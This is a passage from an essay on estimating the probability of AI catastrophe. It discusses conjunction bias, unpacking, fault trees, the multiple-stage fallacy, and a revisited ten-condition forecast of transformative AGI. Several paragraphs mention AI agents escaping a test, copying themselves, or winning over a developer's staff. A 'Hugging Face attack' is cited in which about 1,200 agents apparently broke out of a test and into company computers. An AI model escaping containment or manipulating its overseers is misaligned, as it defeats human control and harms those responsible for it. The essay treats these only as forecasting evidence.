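The error also appears when people supply the probabilities themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports that in earlier experiments, people generally judged two events together to be more probable than their own estimates for the parts implied. The same error is another possible explanation for the superforecasters' answers about Carlsmith's premises, where the median overall estimate was 1% but the medians for the premises multiplied to 0.2%. The separate probabilities may have been too low, as critics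 of long chains suspect, or the overall estimate may have been too high because the forecasters adjusted too little from the probabilities of the premises. We can't tell which from the gap alone.

### When a detailed story seems likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments concern a more basic mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself. That is impossible, because whenever both are true, each one is true.

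In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, but 85% chose it.

The mistake was still common when the wording ruled out reading "bank teller" as a bank teller who is not a feminist, as the students may have done. In another group, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the option that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Asking people which statement they would bet on to win $10 lowered the error rate only to 56%. Training helped more, but of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still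 made the mistake.

Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. The researchers gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank each patient's possible symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical of her condition, but partial paralysis is not. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an untypical symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had read the list, 60 said they had allowed for other symptoms, so they had not taken the listed symptoms to be the patient's only ones.

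The experiment closest to forecasting AI catastrophe took place in July 1982, at a congress in Istanbul. The participants were 115 people, mostly professional analysts who made forecasts or plans. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States, and their geometric mean was 0.47%. The second figure is more than three times the first, even though the second outcome requires everything in the first plus an invasion. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves, but at least one group's estimates must have been badly wrong.

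Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely a result is if its cause happens than how likely both are to happen. A suspension of relations is fairly likely if Russia invades Poland, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though the scenario then covers fewer futures. Suppose one group of forecasters estimates the chance that people permanently lose control to AI by 2070, and another estimates the chance that AI agents escape from a test, copy themselves to thousands of computers and permanently take control by then. The second group may well give the higher number. Detail can also make a rescue seem too likely, for example one in which a serious accident frightens the United States and China into signing a treaty that saves humanity. People can partly guard against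 this by using the chain rule, which means estimating the chance of the cause first and then the chance of the result if the cause happens.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios will tend to overestimate the chance that a careful plan will succeed. A plan succeeds through a few likely steps, which are easy to picture, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. An AI company judging whether its safety plan will work is in much the same position as the people betting on seven draws in a row.

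People make the mistake less often if the question directs their attention to the parts. In one experiment, students estimated what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had also had one. The table shows how many students made the mistake of giving a higher estimate for the second share than for the first.

| Form of the question | Students | Share who made the mistake |
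|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with a question about how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, with a question about how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

This is good evidence that estimating the parts first makes people more consistent, but not that their estimates were accurate. The result may also be hard to reproduce for questions about AI, because a hundred possible futures are harder to picture than a hundred men in a survey. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the 85% and 65% don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life.

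### The same event in more words

People can also give the same event two different probabilities depending on how it is described. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" mean the same thing, but people tend to judge the longer description more likely. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions rather than events. Replacing a general description with a list of specific ways the event could happen is called unpacking. In the paper's experiments, unpacking an event raised its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowered it.

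*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment in which Rottenstreich and Tversky gave people a short account of a criminal trial. One group estimated the chance that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and the other estimated the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher.

People might take a longer description as a hint that the experimenter thinks the event likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake that digit for a hint, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

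Listing dangers unpacks catastrophe, so someone asked about "catastrophe from misaligned systems, terrorism, a laboratory accident or any other use of AI" will probably give a higher number than someone asked about "catastrophe from AI". The four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues unpack survival, so they should make catastrophe seem less likely. Soares's list of requirements is also a list of sixteen ways to fail, so it should make catastrophe seem more likely. By the same reasoning, Carlsmith's chain should make catastrophe seem less likely, because it offers six ways to avoid it. But applying the theory to the chain goes some way beyond the experiments, in which people judged an event from the ways it could happen and did not multiply conditional probabilities.

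Unpacking might improve estimates of whether a project will finish on time. A person asked whether alignment research will be ready by 2035 may imagine the work going as planned. Listing possible setbacks, such as failed experiments, staff shortages and slow reviews, would make a delay seem more likely. People often underestimate how long their projects will take, a mistake known as the planning fallacy, so the more pessimistic estimate could well be more accurate.

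In other cases, it is hard to say whether the short or the long description gives the better answer. The short one may leave people unaware of real possibilities, and the long one may make them overestimate each one's chance. One check is to estimate every outcome separately and see whether the total is 100%. Suppose someone defines four outcomes so that only one can happen, and gives a plateau 35%, successful alignment 30%, successful oversight 25% and destruction 30%. The total is 120%, so at least one estimate is too high. If all four are too high in the same proportion, the chance of destruction should be 25%.

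Checking whether someone's estimates add up to 100% doesn't work on a single P(doom). Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them do add up to 100%. Someone who gives catastrophe 10% and survival 90% will look consistent, even if a longer description of either outcome would have changed both numbers.

### Branches that nobody misses

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when a list is incomplete, using fault trees for a car that fails to start. The trees had four to eight main branches. In one test, mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch, such as the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism or "all other problems". Other mechanics did the same with three main branches removed from the tree.

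Suppose the first group assigned 40 cases to those three branches and 10 to "all other problems". The second group should then have assigned about 50 to "all other problems", because shortening the list doesn't make cars more reliable. But people were quite insensitive to what was missing, and assigned too few cases to "all other problems" and too many to the branches they could see.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for this. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong in which branch, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. These explanations call for different remedies. If people can't think of the missing causes, asking them for more causes before they estimate anything should help. If they trust the tree too much, telling them that it is incomplete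 might be enough.

Estimates of AI catastrophe rely heavily on judgements about what a list leaves out. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for some paths outside his chain, and Cappelen and colleagues expect unlisted ways of surviving to lower their estimates only modestly. If they are like the people in the car experiment, both allowances are too small. Increasing Carlsmith's would raise the estimated risk, while increasing Cappelen and colleagues' would lower it. An estimate based on a list of requirements can be too high if people overlook a requirement, or too low if they overlook a way of managing without one.

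The experiment with cars was a fairly easy test, because mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start and so had a good chance of noticing that a common cause was missing. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and the missing branch may be a cause that no one has thought of yet.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how they divided the causes they did include. According to their abstract, adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but people considered a branch more important when it was split into two. A long explanation of how AI could help terrorists may therefore change an estimate less than listing "biological attacks" and "cyberattacks" as separate dangers.

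### How many categories are on the list

Part of the reason may be that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest this explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, which found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split among whatever categories they are given.

The wording of a question can suggest categories even when nobody lists them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. People may start from a probability of one half if the wording makes them think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, but from one in seven if it makes them compare Sunday with each of the other six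 days.

For AI, suppose a person's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, but their answer is a mixture of 70% evidence and 30% equal shares. (These weights are invented.) With two categories, catastrophe and survival, they will give catastrophe 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. Dividing either category into four changes the answer:

| Categories on the list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
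| Four kinds of survival and one of catastrophe | 13% |
| One kind of survival and one of catastrophe | 22% |
| One kind of survival and four of catastrophe | 31% |

The person has the same evidence in each row, so whoever writes the list can more than double the estimate without saying anything false. One precaution is to ask for the estimate with several lists and see how much it changes.

A chain of yes-or-no questions creates a different problem, because equal shares would pull every answer towards 50%. Suppose a safety effort has ten requirements, each with a true 90% chance of being met. With the same weights as before, the person gives each of them 78%. The true chance of meeting all ten is 35%, but the person's answers multiply to 8%, which is too pessimistic. Bar-Hillel's result suggests that the same person would have guessed too high if they had judged all ten together.

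If the ten likely steps led to catastrophe instead, splitting would make catastrophe seem too unlikely. Unlikely steps reverse the error. Three 10% chances multiply to 0.1%, but a person who estimates each at 22% gets about 1.1%. Leaning towards 50% can therefore make the estimate for a chain too low or too high, depending on how likely its steps really are.

### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

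The strongest evidence for splitting an estimate into parts comes from quantities that somebody can look up. For example, you could estimate how much coffee a city drinks in a year by guessing the number of people, the cups each drinks in a year and the size of a cup, then multiplying. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer either a problem directly or a version split into parts. Their results supported the idea that splitting improves people's judgements, especially on problems they know little about.

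Splitting a problem into parts does not always help. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting made estimates more accurate for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six problems without such answers. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems, and splitting again improved accuracy when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

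The probability of AI catastrophe is clearly uncertain, but people disagree about whether it is extreme. A figure of 10% or 50% is not extreme in the way that a city's yearly coffee consumption is, though Thorstad's 0.00002% might be. This result could therefore support splitting the estimate into parts most strongly for people who think the risk is tiny. But their estimates also depend most on whether the list leaves out paths to catastrophe, and multiplying the listed parts can't correct for missing ones.

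Splitting an estimate into parts may not work as well for the chance of a single event as it does for a quantity such as the amount of coffee people drink. Someone estimating that quantity may guess too many people and too few cups per person, and the errors will partly cancel. Random errors in probabilities can cancel in the same way. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) uses a mathematical model to compare the random error in a split estimate with that in a direct one, based on the properties of the separate judgements.

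How errors in the parts affect the whole depends on how the parts are combined. Suppose a person divides the future into two equally likely kinds of world and estimates the risk in each, with a typical random error of 10 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the average is only about 7 points. When the probabilities in a chain are multiplied, the errors build up. If each of five probabilities is typically off by a tenth of its own value, and the errors are also independent, the product is typically off by about 22% of its value. Splitting still helps if the person's direct estimate would have been off by more than that, which seems quite likely for AI catastrophe.

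But errors in judging AI risk are probably not all random, and splitting an estimate into parts does not cancel errors that push every part in the same direction. A gloomy mood, for example, could raise all six of Carlsmith's probabilities together. Multiplying each by only about 1.5 would be enough to produce the tenfold swings in his own central estimate.

None of these experiments asked about anything like AI catastrophe, so we don't know how large each bias would be in estimates of it. Comparing the two methods directly would require many events whose outcomes people will learn, such as whether a government passes a certain law by a certain date. One group would estimate the probability of each event as a whole, and another would estimate the probabilities of its parts. For events with probabilities near a half, a few hundred questions could reveal a large difference in accuracy.

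Researchers would need many more questions to compare the methods on rare events. Suppose a direct method gives each event a 1% chance and a split method gives it 0.2%, like the superforecasters' two figures for Carlsmith's premises. With 300 unrelated events, the chance that at least one happens is 95% if the direct method is right and 45% if the split method is right. If exactly one happened, the researchers would still have little idea which method to trust.

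## Overconfidence from too many stages, in both directions

Yudkowsky thinks people should stop estimating probabilities by multiplying the chances of successive stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and argues that anyone can use it to make almost any event look improbable, including events that later happened. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% deserves little weight. But Soares's sixteen hurdles are also a series of stages, ending in survival instead of catastrophe, so the same objection could count against a very high estimate of the risk.

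### How a long list produces a small number

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents Yudkowsky's argument that people make three mistakes. One is to multiply unconditional probabilities. Suppose a jar holds a hundred jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first bean is blue is a third. Someone who multiplies a hundred of these thirds together will conclude that drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is practically impossible. The true chance is a third, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to use conditional probabilities adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.

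Another mistake is to treat an optional stage as a required one. Suppose someone thinks a rogue AI has to copy itself onto other computers before it can do serious harm, and gives the copying a 50% chance of success. If the AI could also do serious harm by winning over its developer's staff, and this would work in half of the cases where the copying fails, the chance of getting past this stage is 75%.

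The third mistake is to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If an event has a 90% chance and somebody divides it into ten equally likely stages, each stage must have a chance of about 99%. A person who never goes above 90% for any stage will give the event at most a 35% chance. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, because they have learned to distrust figures like 99%. Someone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more stages.

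The first two mistakes can ruin an estimate with only two stages. The third gets worse as the number of stages grows, so it is the best reason to be suspicious of long lists in particular.

### Donald Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting American elections. In August 2015 Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, and Silver put the chance of nomination at 2%.

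By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 75%. That could mean roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the party convention.

Trump's nomination surprised many people, so Yudkowsky objects less to the 2% than to the 25%. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny, won early states and outlasted most of his rivals probably has loyal voters and weak opponents, which help him collect delegates. Silver should therefore have assigned the later stages more than 50%, conditional on Trump passing the earlier ones. The sixth stage also turned out to be optional, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a convention fight.

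Correcting the last two stages would have made little difference to the August 2015 forecast. If Silver had kept 50% for the first four stages and given the last two 80% and 90%, the product would have been 4.5%. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang 2016) discusses the suggestion that Silver should have started from 10 to 12%. Six stages at about 70% each give a product in that range. It is hard to see how anyone in August 2015 could have known to give each stage 70% rather than 50%.

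Silver did learn something from the early stages. By early January Trump had passed two of them, so Silver's original numbers implied a 6% chance of nomination. Silver's estimate at that point was higher, but still only 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016). Wang, in *Did data journalism lose*, thinks an observer could have recognized Trump as a serious contender by January and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February.

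In May 2016 Silver published an explanation, which Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* summarizes. He thought most of the problem may have been that he based his early forecasts on "educated guesses" instead of a statistical model. He also had a reason to guess low. Four years earlier he had criticized experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later, and Silver thinks he learned that lesson too well. If he already believed that Trump would fail, his six-stage estimate may have reflected that belief rather than caused it.

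One nomination isn't enough to judge a method by. Trump's success is fair evidence that 2% was too low, since it was six times as likely if his true chance was 12%. But an event with a 2% chance still happens one time in fifty, and people remember forecasts that fail this publicly.

### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

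Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For instance, he estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business only for futures in which society had not collapsed. He also tried to account for what success at earlier stages would imply about later ones. If people can one day run a copy of his mind on a computer, computers will probably be very cheap and powerful, so he thought it fairly unlikely that running the copy would cost too much. He admits that it is hard to account for this fully, and considers that difficulty a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

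He had also looked for other routes, such as doctors reviving his body instead of copying his mind, but he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He concedes that his first version contained too many middling probabilities, with so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He had corrected this before Yudkowsky wrote. He says he wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

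Kaufman also points out that two bad examples don't show how often the method fails, and asks for more. His example of success is a company estimating how many visitors to its website will buy something. It multiplies the share who look at a product, the share of those who put it in their basket, and the share of those who then pay. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the final share directly. But the company can count thousands of customers at each step, so it doesn't have to imagine what someone who has put a product in their basket will do next. People estimating the chance of AI catastrophe have to rely on imagination at nearly every step, as do people making estimates for cryonics.

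The chain rule is a theorem, so if every conditional probability is right and every stage is required, the product is right however many stages there are. Someone who thinks a product is too low therefore has to say which probability is too low or which stage is optional. A long list is a good reason to look for such a mistake, but it doesn't prove that there is one. If people followed Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method, they would have to judge the whole at once, which Bar-Hillel's gamblers did badly even when they knew the chance of every draw.

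### The same mistake with a list of dangers

A list of dangers can push an estimate in the other direction. Suppose there are twenty independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a true chance of 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 18%. Someone who feels complacent saying 1%, and gives each danger 5% instead, will get about 64%. People rarely write this calculation out. More often they say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive, which leaves the impression that so many dangers must add up to a large total.

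The same habit can make an estimate of catastrophe too low or too high. Suppose someone never gives any step more than an 80% chance, even when she should be surer. If she breaks catastrophe into ten steps that must all happen, she will give it at most about an 11% chance. If she breaks survival into ten steps instead, she will give survival that same low chance, which implies at least an 89% chance of catastrophe.

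| What has to pass ten steps | Chance of passing all ten | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 11% | 11% |
| Survival | 11% | 89% |

She has been equally cautious about every step in both rows, yet one estimate of catastrophe is eight times the other. If each step to survival really had a 98% chance, the true risk would be 18%, but her caution would have led her to estimate 89%, and she could have thought she was being modest throughout.

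Critics have used this argument against Yudkowsky's own pessimism about AI. Suppose that two dozen things change between today's systems, which people can correct, and a system too powerful to correct, and that people have to handle every change properly on the first attempt. If each change independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need a 99.6% chance. Such high confidence is reasonable if one good method handles nearly all the changes together, but far too high if each change needs its own solution and nobody can practise. Pessimists therefore need to argue that the problems are separate, and optimists that they are not, because the number of problems alone doesn't support either side.

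### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

A later estimate shows how hard these mistakes are to avoid, even for people who know about them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates when advanced AI will arrive, a question close to the one in Carlsmith's first premise. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

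They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour and require that the systems already be in use on a large scale. The table lists their ten conditions, and each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
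| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay themselves | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
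| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

Some of these numbers are calculated from other estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, which would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. They give such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI beyond the deadline, so they put the chance of war derailing it at 30%.

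The 16% for cost depends on how much computation AI will need. They estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that doing that many on the best chips of 2023 would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Reaching $25 an hour would require roughly a hundred-thousandfold improvement. They expect chips to become 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, so the rest has to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They are very unsure how much it will need, so they divide their probability equally among ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less up to many thousands of brains. Combining these with their forecasts for chips gives 16%.

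They knew that readers might suspect a trick, and mention Silver's forecast as an example of what can go wrong. They reply that their conditions don't assume any particular design for AGI, and that their probabilities really are conditional. For example, they would give a substantially lower chance to the necessary growth in chips and electricity if they did not assume that AGI was on its way. They also think AGI's approach would make war and regulation more likely. They point to the 41% for 2100 as evidence that their method can produce a high number, and argue that the short deadline makes the 2043 figure so low.

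The 2100 estimate shows that ten conditions need not multiply to a tiny probability. But it uses probabilities of at least 90% for most conditions and drops one entirely, as anyone would have to do to get a high number from a long list. It can't show whether the 40% and 16% used for 2043 were right.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handled one pair of conditions particularly well. They put the chance of making enough chips at 51% and the chance of building enough power stations at 57%, which multiply to 29%. But both depend on how much computation AI turns out to need. Both are easy if it needs little and nearly impossible if it needs a lot. So they combined the two into a single condition and gave it 46%.

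The paper could have taken this further. By its own figures, in about 94% of the futures where AI costs less than $25 an hour to run, AI needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. Running enough AI to do a tenth of the world's work should then take at most about 3 million silicon wafers. Yet the paper's 46% estimate for chips still allows for a need of over a billion wafers, partly because training could require far more computation than everyday use. Raising that estimate to 75% for this reason would increase the overall estimate only from 0.4% to 0.65%, so most of the disagreement must come from something else.

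### Conditions that can make up for each other

A critic who debated the estimate with one of its authors thought many of the conditions were not required, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and a very capable AI might do useful work with clumsy robots. The critic compared the method to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is only 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one.

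The author replied that conditional probabilities deal with this problem. The critic disagreed, and seems right to me. If the five numbers are independent, each is above average half the time regardless of the others, so the conditional probabilities still multiply to 3%. The mistake is to require all five to be above average. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did let one factor make up for another in their figure for cost, which combines cheaper chips with AI that needs less computation.

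They also disagreed about how quickly AI can learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person, and that people need twenty or thirty years to learn a skilled job. The critic answered that ten thousand copies could practise at once and share what they learned, and that a tenfold saving in time would be enough. The author was not persuaded, because practice in the real world is slow and expensive. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but no simulation exactly reproduces the roads a self-driving car has to handle.

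The author thought the biggest disagreement with the critic was over how much AI would speed up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early AGI to be expensive and unreliable. They note that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped people design better computers, but progress didn't suddenly explode in either case. The critic thought that automated research would shorten the wait dramatically. Someone who agrees with the critic should raise several of the ten probabilities together, since faster research would mean better algorithms, cheaper computation and better robots.

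If transformative AGI arrived sooner, there would also be less time for anything to go wrong. The five kinds of disruption together reduce the estimate by more than 60%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that transformative AGI, if it arrives by 2043 at all, will probably arrive near the end of the period, so a delay of a few years could push it past the deadline. They tell readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce the chances of derailment substantially.

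### The ten conditions in 2026

By October 2026, more than three of the roughly twenty years covered by the estimate had passed. For the first condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had relied on tasks that AI found surprisingly hard, such as walking, reading medical scans and driving. They listed about thirty predictions of self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and judged nearly all of them too early. Waymo has since put driverless taxis into regular service in several American cities, which weakens that example. The agents' planning in the Hugging Face attack is also evidence for a higher estimate. A figure well above 60% now seems reasonable for the algorithms, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried most about reliability, and agents that break out of a test are not reliable.

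There is also good evidence for faster learning, at least for work on a computer. One route Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered was to train AI on enormous records of what people do, so that it could then learn advanced tasks quickly. Language models learn from human writing in much this way, and once a company has trained one, it can run a thousand copies without training each separately. This is much weaker evidence about nursing or cooking, where fewer written records exist and mistakes can hurt someone.

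The Hugging Face attack is also evidence about cost. At $250,000 an hour each, the roughly 1,200 agents in that test would have cost $300 million an hour, which no company would plausibly spend on a test. Agents that can break into a company's computers therefore need far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. Those agents could not do nearly all human work, so the attack doesn't show how much computation transformative AGI would need. But if someone ruled out every level above one brain and divided the probability equally among the remaining five, the chance of getting below $25 an hour would rise from 16% to about 31%.

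Chip production has so far grown much faster than the essay projected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called 50% annual growth in sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips a blistering rate, and put those sales at about $16 billion a year in early 2023. Sales passed $100 billion in the company's financial year to January 2025. Higher prices explain part of this increase, and factories and power stations take years to build, so sales are an imperfect guide to how many chips the world could make in 2040.

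Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that robots would have to last 20,000 hours and cost about $200,000 each, and that the world might need 40 million new ones a year. An attack over the internet is no evidence about whether robots will meet those requirements, so it gives little reason to change the 60% estimate.

They expected governments to become much more likely to intervene as AI approached human abilities. No major government has stopped AI development, but the warning signs are recent, and their 30% estimate for regulation causing a long enough delay still seems reasonable. So does their 10% estimate for AI systems causing a delay, for example by warning people to slow down.

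"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gave a 60% chance that no war, pandemic or depression would derail progress before 2043. Since it was published, there has been no war over Taiwan, no pandemic like that of 1918 and no depression. If the risk is constant over time, the chance of avoiding derailment for the remaining sixteen years or so is 65%.

Suppose someone gives 90% to algorithms, 80% to faster learning, 31% to cost and 70% to chips and electricity, uses the 65%, and keeps the other three numbers. The product is about 4%, ten times the original. If they also decide that AI could transform the economy without robots, the product rises to about 6%. These numbers are illustrative. Someone who doubts that AI can learn physical work quickly would get a lower result.

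Even if the 0.4% were right, it would not rule out a catastrophe before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves note that an AI system could use some extraordinary ability to attack humanity once, without being cheap or able to do most jobs. Carlsmith's APS systems would not need to do most jobs either.

### Checking a product of many stages

One simple check is to estimate the whole before estimating any of the parts. A large difference between that estimate and the product of the parts is a reason to look for a mistake, and its size can suggest what kind. Raising each of Silver's stages from 50% to 70% would have raised his result from 2% to 12%, so small errors in each stage could explain the difference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is harder to reconcile with that of the contest's judges. Even without the conditions about algorithms and learning and all five kinds of disruption,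 their product would be only 4.4%, so reaching 10% requires large changes to several numbers or a different set of conditions.

Another check is to write the opposite outcome as a product too. Someone might say that the world will reach 2043 without transformative AGI only if AI doesn't greatly speed up research, nobody finds a way to run it on far less computation than a brain, and investors don't keep paying for ever larger data centres. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of reaching 2043 without transformative AGI is 51%. That leaves a 49% chance of getting it, more than a hundred times the original estimate. The two figures can't both be right, and here the second list is also faulty, because research could speed up enormously and still leave the world short of robots. Comparing the lists makes both faults easier to notice, because each list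 helps the reader see that a requirement in the other may be optional.

Merging stages helps show whether the number of stages is affecting the answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five kinds of disruption imply a 62% chance that at least one of them prevents transformative AGI by 2043. Someone who accepts all five numbers can check them by asking whether they would also have given 62% to "something delays it for too long". If 40% seems more plausible, at least one of the five chances of disruption is too high. Carlsmith made a similar comparison when he reduced his six premises to three, and his answer hardly changed. The merged figure is not necessarily more accurate, because someone who judges several things at once may forget some of them.

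It also helps to write down in advance how likely the final outcome would be if a given stage happened. In August 2015, Silver could have estimated what Trump's chances would be if Trump had just won New Hampshire and several rivals had dropped out. If the stage does happen and a forecaster's new estimate is much higher than the one they wrote down, they should suspect that their probabilities for the remaining stages are also too low.

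Passing one stage can be a reason for less confidence about the next. Suppose an AI company repairs three faults in its systems, one after another, but each only after it has caused harm. The company has shown that it can repair faults, but it has also failed three times to foresee them. If a fourth fault would be fatal the first time it appeared, that record is a reason to lower our estimate of the company's chance of surviving it.

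## A worked estimate: intractable theory, hardware limits and being too late

Suppose some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by first finding a mathematical theory of how such systems learn and choose. The estimate has three parts, one for each way they could fail. The theory may be intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of work would produce a usable one. If they find one, the method it leads to may need more computing than anyone will pay for. Even an affordable method may come too late, after somebody has built a dangerous system.

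If fifty more years of work would have produced the theory, the theory was tractable but the effort came too late. The researchers may never learn whether the theory was intractable or they ran out of time, because in both cases they have no theory when the dangerous system arrives.

### A programme that starts from theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), runs a programme of this kind, the learning-theoretic agenda. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she describes its aim as a general mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. Researchers could then try to prove that a particular design pursues the goals its user wants. Such a proof would apply only where its assumptions hold, just as a proof that a login system is secure may assume that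 passwords are hard to guess, and so doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday.

Kosoy starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every description of the world that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, learns from what it observes, and takes the actions with the best expected results. No computer, however large, could run it.

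She lists five gaps between AIXI and a usable theory. Real agents have limited computing power. They need to do well in the world they live in, while AIXI is sure to do well only on average over many imaginable worlds. They may care about things they can't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. AIXI describes the world from its own viewpoint, as if physics were a set of rules about what reaches its sensors. There is also no good way to examine a system and tell whether it is an agent and what it wants.

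Kosoy thinks that if researchers closed these gaps, they could build an AI that identifies the agents in its world, works out which of them is its user, infers what the user wants and acts on it. She calls this proposal Physicalist Superimitation and considers it fairly speculative.

Some parts of the problem have no general solution. If an agent must press one of two buttons, one of which causes irreversible ruin, and has no information about which, no way of learning can guarantee that it will do well. If it must guess a password of 40 binary digits, it may need about a trillion attempts, even if the rest of its world is very simple. A usable theory has to exclude such cases using assumptions that still fit the real world, which contains both irreversible mistakes and passwords.

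### What the programme has produced

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution. Most of the work was still ahead, though, and she found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.

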